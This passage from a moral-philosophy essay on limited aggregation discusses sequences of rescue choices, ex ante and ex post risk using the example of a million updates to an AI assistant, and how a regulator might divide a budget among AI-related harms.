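| Total | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | |

A rescuer who follows each day's verdict goes to the second island every time and saves half as many lives, arms and fingers as someone who always goes to the first.

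To turn this into a contradiction, a critic needs three principles about sequences:

1. A choice within a series has the same answer as the same choice made alone.
2. If every choice in a series is right, so is the series.
3. If a series is right, it would also be right to choose its final result in a single decision.

Wu argues that these principles conflict with much else that people believe. Suppose I like coffee and tea in such different ways that an extra dollar wouldn't settle the choice between them. On Monday I may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea plus a dollar. I end up with one of each and no money, when I could have had one of each and two dollars. Duties can work the same way. Perhaps I must endure one more second of pain to spare a hundred strangers an hour of it, but I can't be required to endure decades of pain, one second at a time.

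Wu argues that the three principles mix two ways of making decisions. The rescuer goes to the second island each day if we judge each choice by its own effects, but to the first island each day if we compare whole plans and carry out the best one. Either way is consistent, and the contradiction appears only if we insist on both.

Horton objects both to judging each choice separately and to following a plan. If the rescuer judges each choice separately, he should settle for half as many rescues, even though he should take the better result if offered the whole week's outcome in one decision on Monday. If he follows a plan, what he should do on Monday depends on whether he will live until Wednesday, so a weak heart could change what he should do, which seems implausible. Wu points out that the first objection assumes we should care about whole plans, while the second assumes we should care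 only about the choice at hand. A defender of limited aggregation can accept one assumption and reject the objection that relies on the other.

This convincingly answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether to judge each day on its own or plan across days. Wu suggests that the separateness of persons might favor judging each day on its own, since each choice affects different people and those on Wednesday's islands have no stake in what happens on Monday. Planning seems more reasonable for an institution that knows it will make thousands of similar decisions, because a policy that predictably saves half as many people from each kind of harm would be hard to defend.

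### A million software updates

Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* begins with three beliefs that are hard to reconcile. The first is that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches. The second is that, in a single choice, we should prevent a large enough number of headaches rather than a small enough risk of death. The third is that we may keep making such choices even when we know that someone will eventually die, because otherwise many ordinary activities would be wrong. Lazar argues that we can keep all three beliefs if we consider both the ex ante and ex post perspectives.

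Software is a good test because developers release it in many small updates. Suppose an AI assistant has a billion users and its developer releases a million updates over several years. Each update removes a brief annoyance, with a strength of 0.001, for a different thousand users. Each update also has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a fault that kills one user, who could be any of the billion.

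On the ex ante view, the developer may release all the updates. Even after a million of them, each user's risk of death is about one in a billion, so a complaint about that risk is a thousandth as strong as one about the annoyance. On the ex post view, whether the developer may release them depends on how many updates we judge together.

| Updates judged together | Chance that someone dies | Strongest ex post complaint | Does the annoyance count, with a cut-off of 1/20? |
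|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | Yes |
| 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 | Only just |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | No |
| 1 million | 63% | About 630 | No |

A developer that considers each update separately is permitted to release every one of them. If it considers 21 or more together, it is not permitted to release them, because the annoyances no longer count and there is no other reason to release the updates.

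The conflict arises only because each update helps different people. If a thousand updates all helped the same users, each user would be spared a thousand annoyances, which together would amount to a complaint of strength 1. That is as strong as the strongest complaint about the risk of death from those updates, so the benefits would still count.

Neither answer is satisfactory. If the developer releases all million updates, someone will probably die, and the developer can't excuse this by saying that each release was nearly harmless, since it planned to make them all. But banning any series of more than 20 updates would rule out much ordinary engineering, which is Lazar's third point.

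Suppose the developer could instead test each update for an extra week, which would remove nine-tenths of its risk. For a single update, the risk is so small that the week's delay to a thousand users outweighs it. For the whole program, testing cuts the chance of a death from 63 percent to about 10 percent, and a week of minor annoyance is irrelevant to a reduction that large. The ex post view therefore supports a rule of testing all releases, even though it wouldn't support testing any one of them alone. The rule that Francis defends would not support testing them all, because each user's own risk stays tiny and the annoyances still count.

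Repetition matters more when every release endangers the same people. If a developer took a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone 100 times, each person's risk of death would come to almost 1 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

A risk of that size probably passes Curran's sacrifice test, so it would be relevant even when weighed against certain death. On the ex ante view, the series would then be wrong too, though perhaps no single release would be.

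### From a budget to a list

Limited aggregation works best when a regulator is choosing between two complete plans that each prevent a single kind of harm. Once the regulator has chosen a cut-off and decided how to treat probability, it gets a definite answer. Horton's and Tomlin's cases don't undermine this answer, because they all involve mixed harms, extra options or a series of choices.

Tomlin points out that even people who need money from the same fund don't compete in Voorhoeve's sense, because the fund could usually help any two of them. In an AI version of one of Tomlin's examples, a regulator has $1 million. Repairing a diagnostic system costs $500,000 and would save one life. Protecting each of 40 workers from disability costs $25,000, and protecting each of 10,000 applicants from a lost year of work costs $100. None of the methods below would fund the repair, but they differ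 in how they divide the money between the workers and the applicants.

| Method | Disabilities prevented | Lost years prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all harms that are irrelevant to a death | 40 | 0 |
| Spend the $500,000 that would have saved the life only on harms relevant to death, then spend the rest freely | 20 | 5,000 |
| Prevent just enough disabilities to outweigh the death, then spend the rest freely | 6 | 8,500 |
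| Full aggregation | 0 | 10,000 |

The first method is too strict. Under it, a regulator who could save the life for a few dollars would do so and still ignore the applicants, out of respect for someone who was no longer in danger. Tomlin is undecided between the next two methods, which differ over what respect for the dying person requires. One requires that relevant complaints outweigh hers, and the other that none of the money that could have saved her goes to harms irrelevant to hers.

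Ranking a general list of AI risks is harder still. Scoring the Delphi panel's 24 risks takes 24 numbers, but comparing them two at a time takes 276 verdicts, which may be circular, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. Nearly all those comparisons would involve mixed harms, and Hart acknowledges that the method of pairing similar complaints covers only choices between two options. A government that wants a single permanent ranking could adopt a fixed line like Liao and Lim's and accept the sharp break it brings. Otherwise, it can rank the options open to a particular agency with a particular budget, and redo the ranking whenever those options change.
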